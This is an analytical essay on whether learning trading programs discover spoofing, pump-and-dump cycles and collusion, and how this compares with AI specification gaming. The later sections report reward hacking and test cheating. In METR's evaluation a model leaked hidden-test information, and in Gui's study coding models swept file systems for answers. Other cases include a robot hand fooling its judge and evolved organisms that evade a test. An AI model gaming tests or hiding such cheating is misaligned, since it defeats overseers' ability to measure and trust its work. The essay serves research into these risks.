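*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a rising futures market as a small grid. A trader tries to reach a square that represents a larger holding, and each honest purchase or sale moves it one square. One square is blocked because nobody is offering the contract the trader needs. The researchers gave the trader a separate spoofing action that moves the block out of the way.

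From one square, spoofing reached the goal in two moves, while honest trading took four. Every move cost the same, so spoofing was the best choice there, and it tied with honest trading in most other squares. Honest trading became best everywhere when the researchers raised the cost of a spoofing move from 1 to 4.53 to represent fines, but not when they let spoofing work only one time in ten.

This is closer to a calculation than an experiment, because the program computed the best moves from complete knowledge of the grid. The researchers acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal on other grids and that they chose a grid where it could be. The result shows how a fine can outweigh a gain, but not that a program would discover spoofing on its own.

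In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues left their program even less to learn. Their simulated market has a market maker and 24 ordinary traders, half of whom read the order book. On each visit, the spoofer posts a false bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and a real offer to sell one unit. The program sets only the price of the real offer, and its reward is the change in the value of its cash and holdings since the last visit.

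After 2,500 practice sessions, the program earned more than a spoofer with a fixed pricing rule. A simple search that tried prices at regular steps and kept the best also earned more than the fixed rule. Spoofing was most profitable, and hurt other traders most, where the market maker's orders were sparse and far from the true value. It earned little in liquid markets, where the spoofers ended up behaving much like regular traders. These results are useful evidence about which markets are vulnerable, but the false bid was part of the strategy before training began, so they don't show that a program would discover spoofing on its own.

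### Programs that had only ordinary orders

David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof*, later summarized in *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025), comes closer to showing a program discover manipulation by itself. The program traded in ABIDES, a simulator in which many trading programs share an exchange, and its only goal was profit. It learned to spoof as long as it could place and cancel limit orders, without being given spoofing as an action. However, the simulator included traders who forecast prices from the order book and could therefore be misled.

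Byrd then tried to train the program not to spoof. He added a component that had learned to recognize known spoofing strategies and discouraged actions that would continue a similar pattern. This greatly reduced spoofing, but it would probably work less well against a form of manipulation that nobody had described beforehand.

A program can also manipulate a market without false orders, by trading to move a benchmark, which is a published reference price that other contracts use and that is often computed from recent trades. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays $1,000 for every cent the benchmark rises. If overpaying for shares costs $200 and lifts the benchmark by a cent, the trader gains $800, although every order was genuine. Megan Shearer and co-authors studied this kind of manipulation in a version of the simulator that Gu and colleagues used. According to Gu and colleagues, their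 results illustrate that a program whose sole goal is profit can find manipulative practices.

### When a market maker's best strategy includes manipulation

*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) derives mathematically when a market maker's program will manipulate the order book. The result applies to any program that eventually learns the best strategy available to it.

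At each step, the program can post a small or a large limit order on either side, buy or sell one unit with a market order, or do nothing. It cancels any unfilled limit order before the next step. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus a penalty that grows with the square of its inventory. The book is buy-heavy if the amount at the best bid is more than twice the amount at the best offer, sell-heavy if it is less than half, and neutral otherwise.

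The state of the book matters because other traders respond to it. These are the figures for Apple shares on Nasdaq in April 2023:

| State of the book | Market orders to buy, per second | Chance that an offer trades within a second | Chance that a bid trades within a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 0.060 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 0.176 | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Buy-heavy | 0.525 | 19.1% | 11.8% |

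A program that wants to sell can therefore post a large bid, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then post an offer that is more likely to trade. García Arenas (2025) develops the same model in a doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, and stresses that only the sequence of actions is manipulative, not any single action on the program's list.

Cartea and colleagues prove that such sequences are optimal for some range of inventory penalties if offers trade more often than bids in a buy-heavy book and bids trade more often than offers in a sell-heavy one. Apple, Amazon and Intel meet both conditions, whether a step lasts half a second, one second or five. If the penalty is very small, the program keeps buying, and if it is very large, the program sells immediately with a market order. Manipulation also disappears as the spread approaches zero,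 because a limit order then gets no better price than a market order.

The table suggests why the program loses little by placing a large bid before trying to sell. If the book is sell-heavy and stays that way unless the program tilts it, two ordinary attempts to sell succeed 19.9 percent of the time, and a single attempt after a large bid succeeds 19.1 percent of the time. The large bid also has a 22 percent chance of buying a share, which earns the program half the spread.

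That last step understates the manipulator's risk. If somebody trades against the large bid, the program buys only one unit, whereas a real spoofer could be stuck with the whole order. The main version also assumes that a large order always tilts the book. García Arenas relaxed several assumptions, including the one-unit limit, and found that manipulation could still arise. But the probabilities in the table come from a market in which most large bids were presumably genuine. If many programs posted them to mislead, other traders would probably stop reacting, and the conditions might no longer hold.

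The model can also be used to apply the legal test of intent to a program. Cartea and colleagues call a sequence spoofing if the program's expected reward is higher when its large order does not trade. For other inventory penalties, the expected reward is higher when the large order trades, and the sequence is an attempt to buy and resell. A court could not question the program as it questioned Coscia, but an expert could calculate these expected rewards.

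### Why a round trip can pay

Two studies from July 2026 examine whether a program can profit from its own effect on the price, without modeling the order book. Large orders usually move prices by less than in proportion to their size. Inverso and colleagues describe the best-known version of this relationship, the square-root law, under which buying or selling a total quantity *Q* moves the price by an amount roughly proportional to √*Q*.

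Suppose buying 100 shares raises a $10.00 price by one cent, and each trade takes place at the average of the prices before and after it. A trader buys 100 shares four times and then sells all 400 at once.

| | Impact proportional to size | Square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the four purchases | $10.04 | $10.04 |
| Average price paid | $10.02 | $10.02 |
| Fall caused by selling 400 shares | 4 cents | 2 cents |
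| Average price received | $10.02 | $10.03 |
| Profit | $0 | $4 |

With square-root impact, four small purchases raise the price more than one large sale of the same total size lowers it. A round trip that profits on average from its own price impact is, in everyday terms, a pump-and-dump. Economists call it "price manipulation," even though it involves no false orders.

### Learning to pump and dump

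Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo found in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) that a program can learn to make such trades from practice alone. Their simulated market has no other traders, and a formula and random noise determine the price. Each trade moves the price permanently, in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.1, so an order ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as much. The program also pays a temporary cost that rises with trade size.

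Each round lasts 21 steps. At each step, the program receives its holdings, the price and the step number, and can buy or sell up to 15 units. It must finish with no holdings. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy during the first 20 steps and sell everything at the last.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with two kinds of calculation. One knew the market's formula and all its numbers. The other knew only the form of the formula and estimated the numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The table gives the average profit per round in 1,000 new rounds, in ten-thousandths of a unit of price. (For the estimated versions, it is an average over 100 repetitions.)

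| Noise per step | All numbers known | Estimated from 500 orders | Estimated from 5,000 orders | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 23 | −1,071 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.003 | 25 | −2,562 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.0168 | 48 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |

The learning program clearly beat the calculation that had only 500 orders to estimate from, which put the exponent between 0.20 and 0.99, depending on the noise, when its true value was 0.1. In the market with medium noise, the program also beat the calculation that used 5,000 orders. It earned far less than the calculation with complete knowledge, but its results varied less because it traded so little. Its profit was statistically distinguishable from zero in the two less noisy markets, but in the noisiest market no method's profit was.

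The researchers derived the noisiest setting, in which the manipulation is not detectably profitable, from the volatility of Microsoft shares in April 2018. But their estimate is for an entire order lasting 0.39 of a day, and the simulation seems to apply it to each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it would be about 0.0037, close to the medium setting, so the lack of detectable profit in the noisiest setting may not apply to a realistic market.

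A more serious doubt is how much the program discovered. The rules forced it to sell at the last step. Its reward formula also counts the value of a purchase as a gain, although the paper's formula for cash correctly counts it as a cost. Tsaknaki and colleagues attribute the program's preference for buying to this formula, and when they reversed the sign, the program sold first instead. Since their market treats buying and selling alike, either direction can be profitable. The reward and the rules therefore seem to have determined the basic pattern of the strategy, leaving the program mainly to learn how much to trade.

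The size of its profit supports this. According to the paper's formula, a trader who buys at a constant rate for 20 steps and sells everything at the last step can earn at most about 0.0005 on average, which is what the program earned in the calmer markets. Selling over the last three steps would earn about twice as much, but the program did not find that strategy.

The exponent of 0.1 also makes manipulation unusually easy. If the exponent were 0.5 (a square root) and the other numbers stayed the same, the best strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed would earn about a twentieth as much.

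### Repeated cycles in a market of followers

Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, gave their program a more detailed market and more choices. The program controls an institution with money equal to a quarter of the value of one stock's freely traded shares. Once a day, it chooses how much of the stock to buy and how much to sell. It trades against 20,000 small investors, most of whom follow the trend. After a five-day rise of 5 percent, for example, 57 percent of the trend followers buy.

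Zhou and colleagues trained the program with an evolutionary search, which tests 40 versions of a small neural network, creates new versions from the best ones and repeats this 800 times. This is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but it fits the definition of an automated optimizer at least as well as reinforcement learning does, because it selects strategies purely by their score.

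The selected program repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for 38 days to push the price up, sold for 130 days and waited for 28. Over 2,000 trading days, or about eight years, it completed 8 to 11 cycles and earned an average of 37.7 percent, which is only roughly 4 percent a year. Buying and holding lost 33.4 percent over the same period, and simple rules that followed or opposed the trend lost a little.

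Buying from oneself, known as wash trading, raises the price in this market because the researchers programmed it to. When they removed this effect, the program still earned 39.7 percent, in slightly fewer cycles. The reward also originally included a bonus for completing cycles, but a program trained without the bonus still produced 6 to 11 cycles. The program therefore probably discovered the cycles itself, although the researchers tested removing the wash-trading effect only on a program that had already learned its strategy.

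The program may also have learned the length of the test. In a 4,000-day run, it completed 10 cycles, barely more than its average of 9 in 2,000 days. One of its inputs was a day counter, which could explain why it nearly stopped after the period it had trained on.

The evidence for the word "necessary" in the title is weaker. Zhou and colleagues reduced the market to two equations, one for the price and one for the institution's holdings. With square-root impact, even a tiny imbalance between buying and selling moves the price noticeably. If the institution has more than about 1.3 percent of the value of the traded shares, the equations then produce a self-sustaining cycle, even with no small investors. With proportional impact, small imbalances have too little effect, and the price settles.

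The paper does not report training a program in a market with proportional impact, so the claim is about the equations. Programs also made money with capital below the threshold, so profitable trading did not depend on a self-sustaining cycle. The paper is also inconsistent about a market of small investors alone. Its summary says that proportional impact makes this market stable, but its analysis says that proportional impact makes it unstable when the investors follow the trend strongly enough.

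The programs in the two July studies also traded in opposite ways, probably because their markets had different rules. One bought slowly and sold at once, and the other bought quickly and sold slowly. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' market, price impact never fades, whereas in the other the price drifts back toward a fixed value and small investors react less while the institution is selling. A program that learned in one of these markets would probably lose money in the other.

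Both markets also apply the impact formula to each trade separately, so splitting a purchase into four parts increases its effect on the price, which may not happen in real markets. The effect doubles with square-root impact and grows about 3.5 times with the exponent of 0.1. But Inverso and colleagues describe the square-root law as a rule about the total quantity, with the impact depending only weakly on how a trader splits it. If that is right, buying 400 shares in four parts would raise the price about as much as selling them at once would lower it, and the profit in the earlier example would vanish. A single firm's trades may not follow the law exactly, so some opportunity could remain, but the simulations probably exaggerate it.

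Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta, in which an evolutionary search found a pump-and-dump strategy against simulated trend followers. The profit came from other traders' predictable reactions, so the strategy is closer to Byrd's spoofing than to exploiting a formula.

### Programs that cooperate without communicating

Programs that learn in the same market can affect each other. Cartea and colleagues ran their model with two market makers, each using its own program. If one posts a large bid while the other posts a large offer, the orders offset each other and neither tilts the book. The programs learned to avoid this, and each took advantage of the other's false orders.

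In the version for Amazon shares with half-second steps, both programs started with four units to sell. Without learning to take account of each other, they carried out about 15 and 32 manipulative sequences in 50 steps. When they learned while trading, the numbers fell to about 1 and 15, so one program did nearly all the manipulation, and the two never posted opposing large orders. Nobody instructed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through the order book.

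Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied collusion more directly in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated traders had private information about an asset and learned separately. The traders came to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised each one's profit and made prices less accurate. The researchers distinguish two causes. Sometimes the programs learned to respond to a rival's aggressive trading in a way that made it unprofitable. In other cases, each program lost money on a few aggressive trades by bad luck and stopped trying them.

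The second case hardly resembles a conspiracy, since each program learned badly in the same way. Other traders are worse off in either case, but in the second a regulator looking for an agreement would find none, and a better learning method might be enough to remove the problem.

### From a simulator to a live market

None of these experiments put a learning program on a live market. The summary of García Arenas's thesis says that algorithms "will learn to manipulate Nasdaq's limit order book," but this is a prediction from a model that uses Nasdaq data. The prediction assumes that the program finds the best strategy, which takes a lot of practice.

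Training a trading program on a live market would be expensive. In the simulated market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, trading at the highest allowed rate for one round costs about 1.4 units in temporary impact, nearly 3,000 times the trained program's profit per round. Most exploratory rounds would cost less, but a firm would still have good reason to train its program off the live market.

Past market records are a simpler alternative to simulation, but a program trained only on them cannot learn to spoof, because the recorded traders do not react to its orders. To learn that false bids attract buyers, a program must trade against real people or a simulation of how they react. The simulator is therefore a possible source of manipulation. If its traders are easier to mislead than real ones, the program may learn an illegal strategy that also loses money in real markets.

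It is harder to judge how quickly real traders would adapt. In most of these experiments the other traders follow fixed rules, which favors the manipulator. Wang and Wellman's earlier simulations let traders change strategy, and some still read the order book after spoofing began, so adaptation might weaken manipulation without ending it.

Cartea and colleagues note that European rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms for unintended behavior. Their experiments suggest that checking each type of order separately would not be enough, because no single order in their model is manipulative by itself. A firm would have to test sequences of orders in a simulation whose traders react to the order book.

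In September 2023 the SEC approved Nasdaq's Dynamic Midpoint Extended Life Order, an order type that uses a program Nasdaq developed with reinforcement learning. These orders trade at the midpoint between the best bid and offer, but only after a short wait, which makes them less attractive to traders in a hurry. In the original version the wait was the same for every stock. In the new version the program adjusts it for each stock during the day. Because the program chooses only how long orders wait, within set limits, it cannot post a false order and has far less room than Byrd's trader to find a strategy that its designers did not intend.

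## What the cases share, and whether they are evidence about automated optimizers

The table compares ten strategies by who devised them, what they used, whether the exchange knew or helped, how long they lasted and what ended them. The last two strategies come from simulated markets.

| Strategy | Who devised it | What it used | Did the exchange know or help? | How long it lasted | What ended it |
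|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading against stale quotes | People at trading firms | The rule that matches orders one at a time | Yes, and exchanges sell the speed it needs | Measured since 2005 and still common | Nothing so far |
| Trading for the rebate | People at trading firms | Fee schedules | Yes, exchanges pay the rebate | Since at least 2004 | Nothing, though a lower fee cap is due in 2027 |
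| Locking quotes for the rebate (alleged) | People at ECNs | Dealers' programs that stopped in a locked market | The ECNs allegedly did it themselves | Reported in 2004 | The SEC's ban of 2005 |
| Hide Not Slide | Staff of a trading firm | The ban on locked markets | Yes, Direct Edge built it | Since 2009 | Nothing, and the SEC approved it in 2014 |
| Early fill messages at CME | Traders | The sequence of the exchange's messages | CME knew by 2012 and tried to fix it | Years before 2013, and again by 2018 | CME's upgrades, perhaps not for good |
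| Message fragments at Eurex (alleged) | Probably engineers | Network switches and a limit that ignored fragments | Eurex allowed custom patterns | Three years, by Mosaic's account | A new limit in April 2026 |
| Latour's faulty sweep orders | Nobody, since they were mistakes | Exchanges' trust in the sender's promise | No | 15 months for the larger fault | Questions from FINRA |
| Coscia's spoofing | Coscia | Other programs' reading of the order book | No | Ten weeks in 2011 | He had stopped about three years before his indictment |
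| Spoofing in Byrd's simulator | A learning program | Simulated traders' reading of the order book | The researcher built the market | The experiment | An added component greatly reduced it |
| Price cycles in Zhou and colleagues' market | An evolutionary search | A price formula and simulated trend followers | The researchers built the market | 8 to 11 cycles in 2,000 simulated days | The end of the test |

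None of the eight real cases contains evidence that an automated search or a learning program found the strategy. The way the cases became known weakens this as evidence that such programs don't find strategies like these. Coscia's case came out in a trial where his programmer testified, and Direct Edge's in a settlement that quoted a customer's request. A strategy that a search had picked from thousands of candidates would leave no such request, and the firm would have no reason to publish it. Learned strategies could also be common in the London races without anyone outside the firms knowing.

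The last column also shows that gaps rarely closed until somebody outside the profiting firm, often a rival that was losing money, complained or asked questions. Mosaic complained about Eurex, and Quantlab's chief operating officer wrote about CME.

### The argument that the record is evidence

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Markets reward trading firms for profit, whatever means they use to earn it.
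2. Under this reward, and with many attempts, firms found and used openings that the rule-makers had not planned for.
3. An automated optimizer also works for a score, and it can make far more attempts.
4. Automated optimizers will therefore find and use such openings too.

The cases support the first step well. Z, the invented spoofer, earned $1, the same as an honest maker would have earned with the same two quotes, so training a program only on profit would not favor the honest method.

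The record cannot support the stronger claim usually made at the second step, that traders find nearly every gap, because a gap that nobody found leaves no trace. Some firms did not know about CME's early messages even after others had traded on them for years. The record does show that even very small gaps can attract traders. At Eurex, firms competed over a few nanoseconds.

Repairs also tend to open new gaps. The SEC's ban on locked markets, itself a repair, led to Hide Not Slide. In Europe, a cap on dark pools moved trading into periodic auctions that let traders do much the same thing.

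Aldridge describes a similar case on public blockchains. Many of them process transactions in batches, somewhat as Budish and his co-authors proposed for stocks. But a participant called a block builder decides which transactions go into each batch and in what order, and can use or sell the power to put one trade ahead of another. She calls the resulting profit an institutionalized form of the front-running (trading ahead of an order one knows is coming) that batch auctions were meant to remove. This is a looser example than the other two because blockchain designers were not trying to repair stock exchanges, but batching did not prevent front-running once somebody controlled the order inside the batch.

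For the third step, suppose that one version in a thousand of a trading program happens to exploit a flaw in the rules and earns more than any version that doesn't. A firm that tries ten versions has about a 1 percent chance of including such a version. With 1,000 versions the chance is 63 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent. Whenever an exploiting version is in the set, the firm keeps it because it has the best score, even if nobody wanted the exploit or noticed it.

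The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the fourth, because it assumes that reward and repetition produced the behavior. Coscia had a single idea, based on understanding why other traders would react, so the arithmetic about a thousand versions does not describe it. The argument explains Hide Not Slide even less well, because Firm A asked for what it wanted. Latour's fault also fits badly, since it was not selected for being profitable.

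### The argument that people, not programs, are the subject

The opposite argument is that people devised the strategies whose origins are best known, and their programs carried out instructions. On this view, those strategies are not evidence about what automated optimizers do on their own.

The exchanges' role strengthens this argument. Specification gaming normally surprises the designer, but Direct Edge built Hide Not Slide for a customer, and Eurex openly supported a form of speculative triggering. In these cases, a business was bargaining with its best customers. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer helping a program get around the developer's own test.

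Another difference is that a reinforcement learning program gets its objective from someone else, whereas Coscia did not get his from the exchanges. He wanted money, and his programs served that purpose exactly as he intended. A trading firm's program would have the structure of specification gaming if it followed its owner's stated instructions but defeated the owner's purpose. Latour comes closest, because its program broke rules that the firm presumably meant to follow, but it did so by accident.

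This point about goals holds for spoofing but not for the cases that involve fees and priority. The SEC wrote Rule 611, and exchanges pay rebates, to encourage people to display orders. Both are rewards that one party sets to influence another's behavior, which is close to what an AI designer does. Hide Not Slide gave a trader priority for a price it had not displayed, so the trader collected the reward without doing what the reward was for. The trader also had its own goal, but so does a student who copies homework to get a good job, and the copying still defeats the purpose of the homework.

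The authorship argument is also harder to apply when programs interact, because even programs that learn nothing can produce results their programmers did not choose. The two programs in Eurodollar futures reacted to each other and produced a cycle that neither firm seems to have wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar but harmless case from 2011, in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook.

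The simulated markets are the other exception, since Byrd's program learned to spoof by itself. A defender of the authorship argument can correctly reply that researchers built a market in which spoofing would be profitable. But spoofing was also profitable in the real market where Coscia traded, at least until he was prosecuted.

Laboratory results that Aldridge recounts suggest a middle position. In 1993 Gode and Sunder let programs trade at random, barred only from trading at a loss. These programs' gains from trade came close to those human traders achieved, whereas programs without the restriction did much worse. Aldridge concludes that the outcome depends mostly on market structure and less on how sophisticated the traders are. If so, the record is mainly evidence about rules, and it matters less who exploited them. But the experiment shows only that good rules can make up for a lack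 of skill. Finding the early messages at CME took precise timing and an idea of how to use it, which random trading would hardly ever have supplied.

### Specification gaming in AI systems

The comparison with AI systems depends on what those systems have done. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report that their team at DeepMind had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes several that resemble the trading cases.

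| What the strategy used | In markets | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in written rules | Hide Not Slide, which gave priority to a price nobody could see | Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, won a fleet-building contest two years running with exploits such as a huge number of stationary, defenseless ships |
| A payment for an intermediate step | Locking quotes to collect the rebate | A program in a boat-racing game circled and hit the same targets without finishing the race |
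| A side effect of the machinery | Early fill messages at CME | A program meant to design an oscillator designed a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers |
| Another party's judgment | Coscia's false orders | A simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object, so that the human judge thought it had grasped the object |

The boat race has an exact explanation that also applies to rebates. The designers had added a bonus for hitting targets along the route, to help the program learn. Such bonuses can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based." In the simplest form of a potential-based bonus, the designer assigns a value to each situation, and the bonus equals the change in that value. If the program returns to its starting point, the changes add up to zero, so it gains nothing by circling.

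An exchange's rebate does not have this property. A maker that buys and resells at the same price ends up with its original position and two rebates, and it can repeat this as often as others will trade with it. Unlike the boat's laps, though, each repetition is useful, because it lets two other traders trade when they want to. The rebate is a poor reward only where the extra orders help nobody, as at the back of a long queue.

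Krakovna and colleagues also write that undesirable solutions and desirable new ones lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate them. In 2016 people admired a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it win the game. A program that flips a Lego block over, because its reward is the height of the block's bottom face, has found a new solution in much the same sense. The list's entry on the game *Montezuma's Revenge* even adds that the supposed flaw may be an intentional feature. Trading has the same difficulty, since firms and critics disagreed about whether CME's early messages did any harm.

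In one case on the list, a researcher wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop copying while it lasted. He then randomized the test's inputs, and they evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed. The organisms adapted to each version of the test, much as firms adapted to the SEC's rules, but they did so through mutation and selection, without understanding what the researcher wanted.

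The examples on the list come from many unrelated projects, and people submitted some because they were surprising or funny. The list therefore shows that specification gaming happens, but not how often. More recent evaluations give a better idea of its frequency.

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test or used a method that the task ruled out. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and its measurement of task length depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

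| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

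The model's behavior most resembles trading in its use of intermediate submissions, which, like the canary orders at CME, were useful for the information they revealed. But METR could decide afterward to count a success obtained by cheating as a failure, while a profitable trade pays immediately and only a regulator can take the money back later, as the SEC did with Latour's $2.8 million.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, tested coding models on unseen problems in an environment he had secured against answer leaks. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some went on to inspect the database behind that history or sweep the whole file system for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, and that it is not a sign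 of intelligence.

If he is right, a model may keep looking for leaked answers out of habit even where there are none, whereas a trading firm that understood why canary orders were profitable would have little reason to keep sending them after CME had fixed the timing. But the models' attempts do not prove mere habit, since searching can be sensible when an answer might be hidden somewhere, especially if the honest route seems hopeless.

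*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides better evidence that training causes the behavior. It compared how often two related DeepSeek models engaged in "reward hacking", which means exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation to get a high reward without doing the intended task. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version with reinforcement learning, did this substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. This is one pair of models, but it bears directly on the third step of the first argument, because training toward a score seems to have increased the search for gaps.

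*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces such behavior in AI agents to rewards that depend only on the final outcome and to tests too rigid to cover everything an agent might do. Trading has counterparts to both, since profit rewards only the outcome and Eurex's monitoring, according to Mosaic, missed the message fragments. The survey recommends supervising the process as well as the outcome, as Byrd's remedy for spoofing did.

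### Claims about markets and AI agents

Hammond and colleagues draw both a warning and remedies from financial markets. They argue that AI systems can come to collude or mislead other traders because it is profitable, even if their developers don't intend it. Their main trading example is the program by Megan Shearer and co-authors that learned to manipulate a benchmark in a simulator. Michael Wellman co-wrote both the Hammond report and Wang's spoofing simulations, so these sources are not fully independent.

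Hammond and colleagues also take evidence from a real market, German gasoline, where filling stations began adopting adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. According to a study their report cites, margins rose by 28 percent in places with two competing stations and by 9 percent in places with any competition. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the programs adapted their strategies to collude. This is the closest thing to a live case of learned behavior in a market, but it leaves open the same question as the trading records. Higher margins do not show whether a program learned to avoid price cuts or its seller wrote a rule for matching competitors' prices.

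They use the 2010 flash crash as an example of programs reacting to one another faster than people could intervene, and they accept that high-frequency programs contributed to the crash without causing it. Because people had written those programs' strategies, the crash supports the claim about speed and feedback but is little evidence of what a learning program would discover.

Hammond and colleagues give several caveats that weaken the comparison. Most pricing and trading programs are simple compared with current AI systems, and it may be hard to say that such programs intend anything. The researchers add that work on collusion among AI systems is mostly speculative or confined to simple settings. They still expect the risk to grow, because firms have large financial incentives to use more capable and adaptive programs.

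Their remedies from finance include automatic trading halts and changes to the tick size. The report contradicts itself on tick size. It cites the same 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues both for the finding that a larger tick can obstruct collusion and for the idea that a smaller tick may reduce the incentive to collude. The first reading is more specific, but anyone applying a lesson from market regulation should check the original study before choosing a direction.

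Kurshan and colleagues go further than Hammond and colleagues, writing that AI agents exhibit reward hacking and specification gaming, and that this leads to criminal behavior such as price collusion and market manipulation. The trading evidence they describe comes from simulations, in which nobody can commit a crime, so "could lead to" would be a fairer summary.

Both groups also describe what appears to be the same 2020 experiment by Wang and Wellman, in which one program tried to spoof while another tried to detect it. Kurshan and colleagues emphasize that the first program learned to disguise its spoofing as market making, and that the detector eventually forced it to become an honest market maker. Hammond and colleagues describe spoofing as a known tactic that the program adapted to evade better and better detectors, which made it less effective. The second description matters for the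 question of discovery, because a program that starts with a known form of manipulation only has to find a disguise. In both accounts, hiding the manipulation weakened it, which is a more encouraging result than in the case of the fast-copying organisms.

Few critics have addressed the comparison directly. The most relevant criticism is Gui's view that what looks like cleverness is a habit learned from flawed training. If this holds for trading, a firm could prevent much of the problem by fixing the simulator in which it trains its programs. This seems plausible for a program that exploits an unrealistic price formula, as the program in Tsaknaki and colleagues' market may have done. It is less plausible for spoofing, since even an accurate simulator would include traders who can be misled.

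### What each kind of case can support

The strategies that people devised are good evidence about rules. They show that a reward for a measurable step, such as posting an order, attracts people who collect it without serving its purpose, and that exchanges may protect a gap that earns them money. Both lessons apply whether a person or a program is trading. Some of the gaps were predictable from the design, since Inverso and colleagues point out that races arise wherever many independent processes share a system without a common schedule. The cases are poor evidence of how likely a program is to find a gap by itself, because none of them involved a program searching for one.

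A tester who read only an exchange's rulebook or a record of a program's intended orders would have missed the problems in the CME, Eurex and Latour cases. Anyone who supervises a learning program therefore has to look at the messages that the firm and the exchange actually send.

Simulations such as Byrd's can show that a profit score and a set of ordinary actions are enough to produce manipulation, at least against traders who react in fixed ways, but not how often a program would manipulate a live market.

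The evaluations by METR and Gui are the best evidence that current AI systems look for gaps when nobody has told them to. They involve software tasks with fixed tests. Nobody loses money when the program cheats on a test, so nobody complains, and someone has to read the program's work to find the cheating. METR regards the open cheating it found as partly reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse behavior. It says it could become more worried if it saw much less cheating in later models, because they might have learned to hide it. By the same reasoning, the lack of any publicly known case of a learning program exploiting a live exchange could mean either that there have been none or that nobody has looked at the right records.
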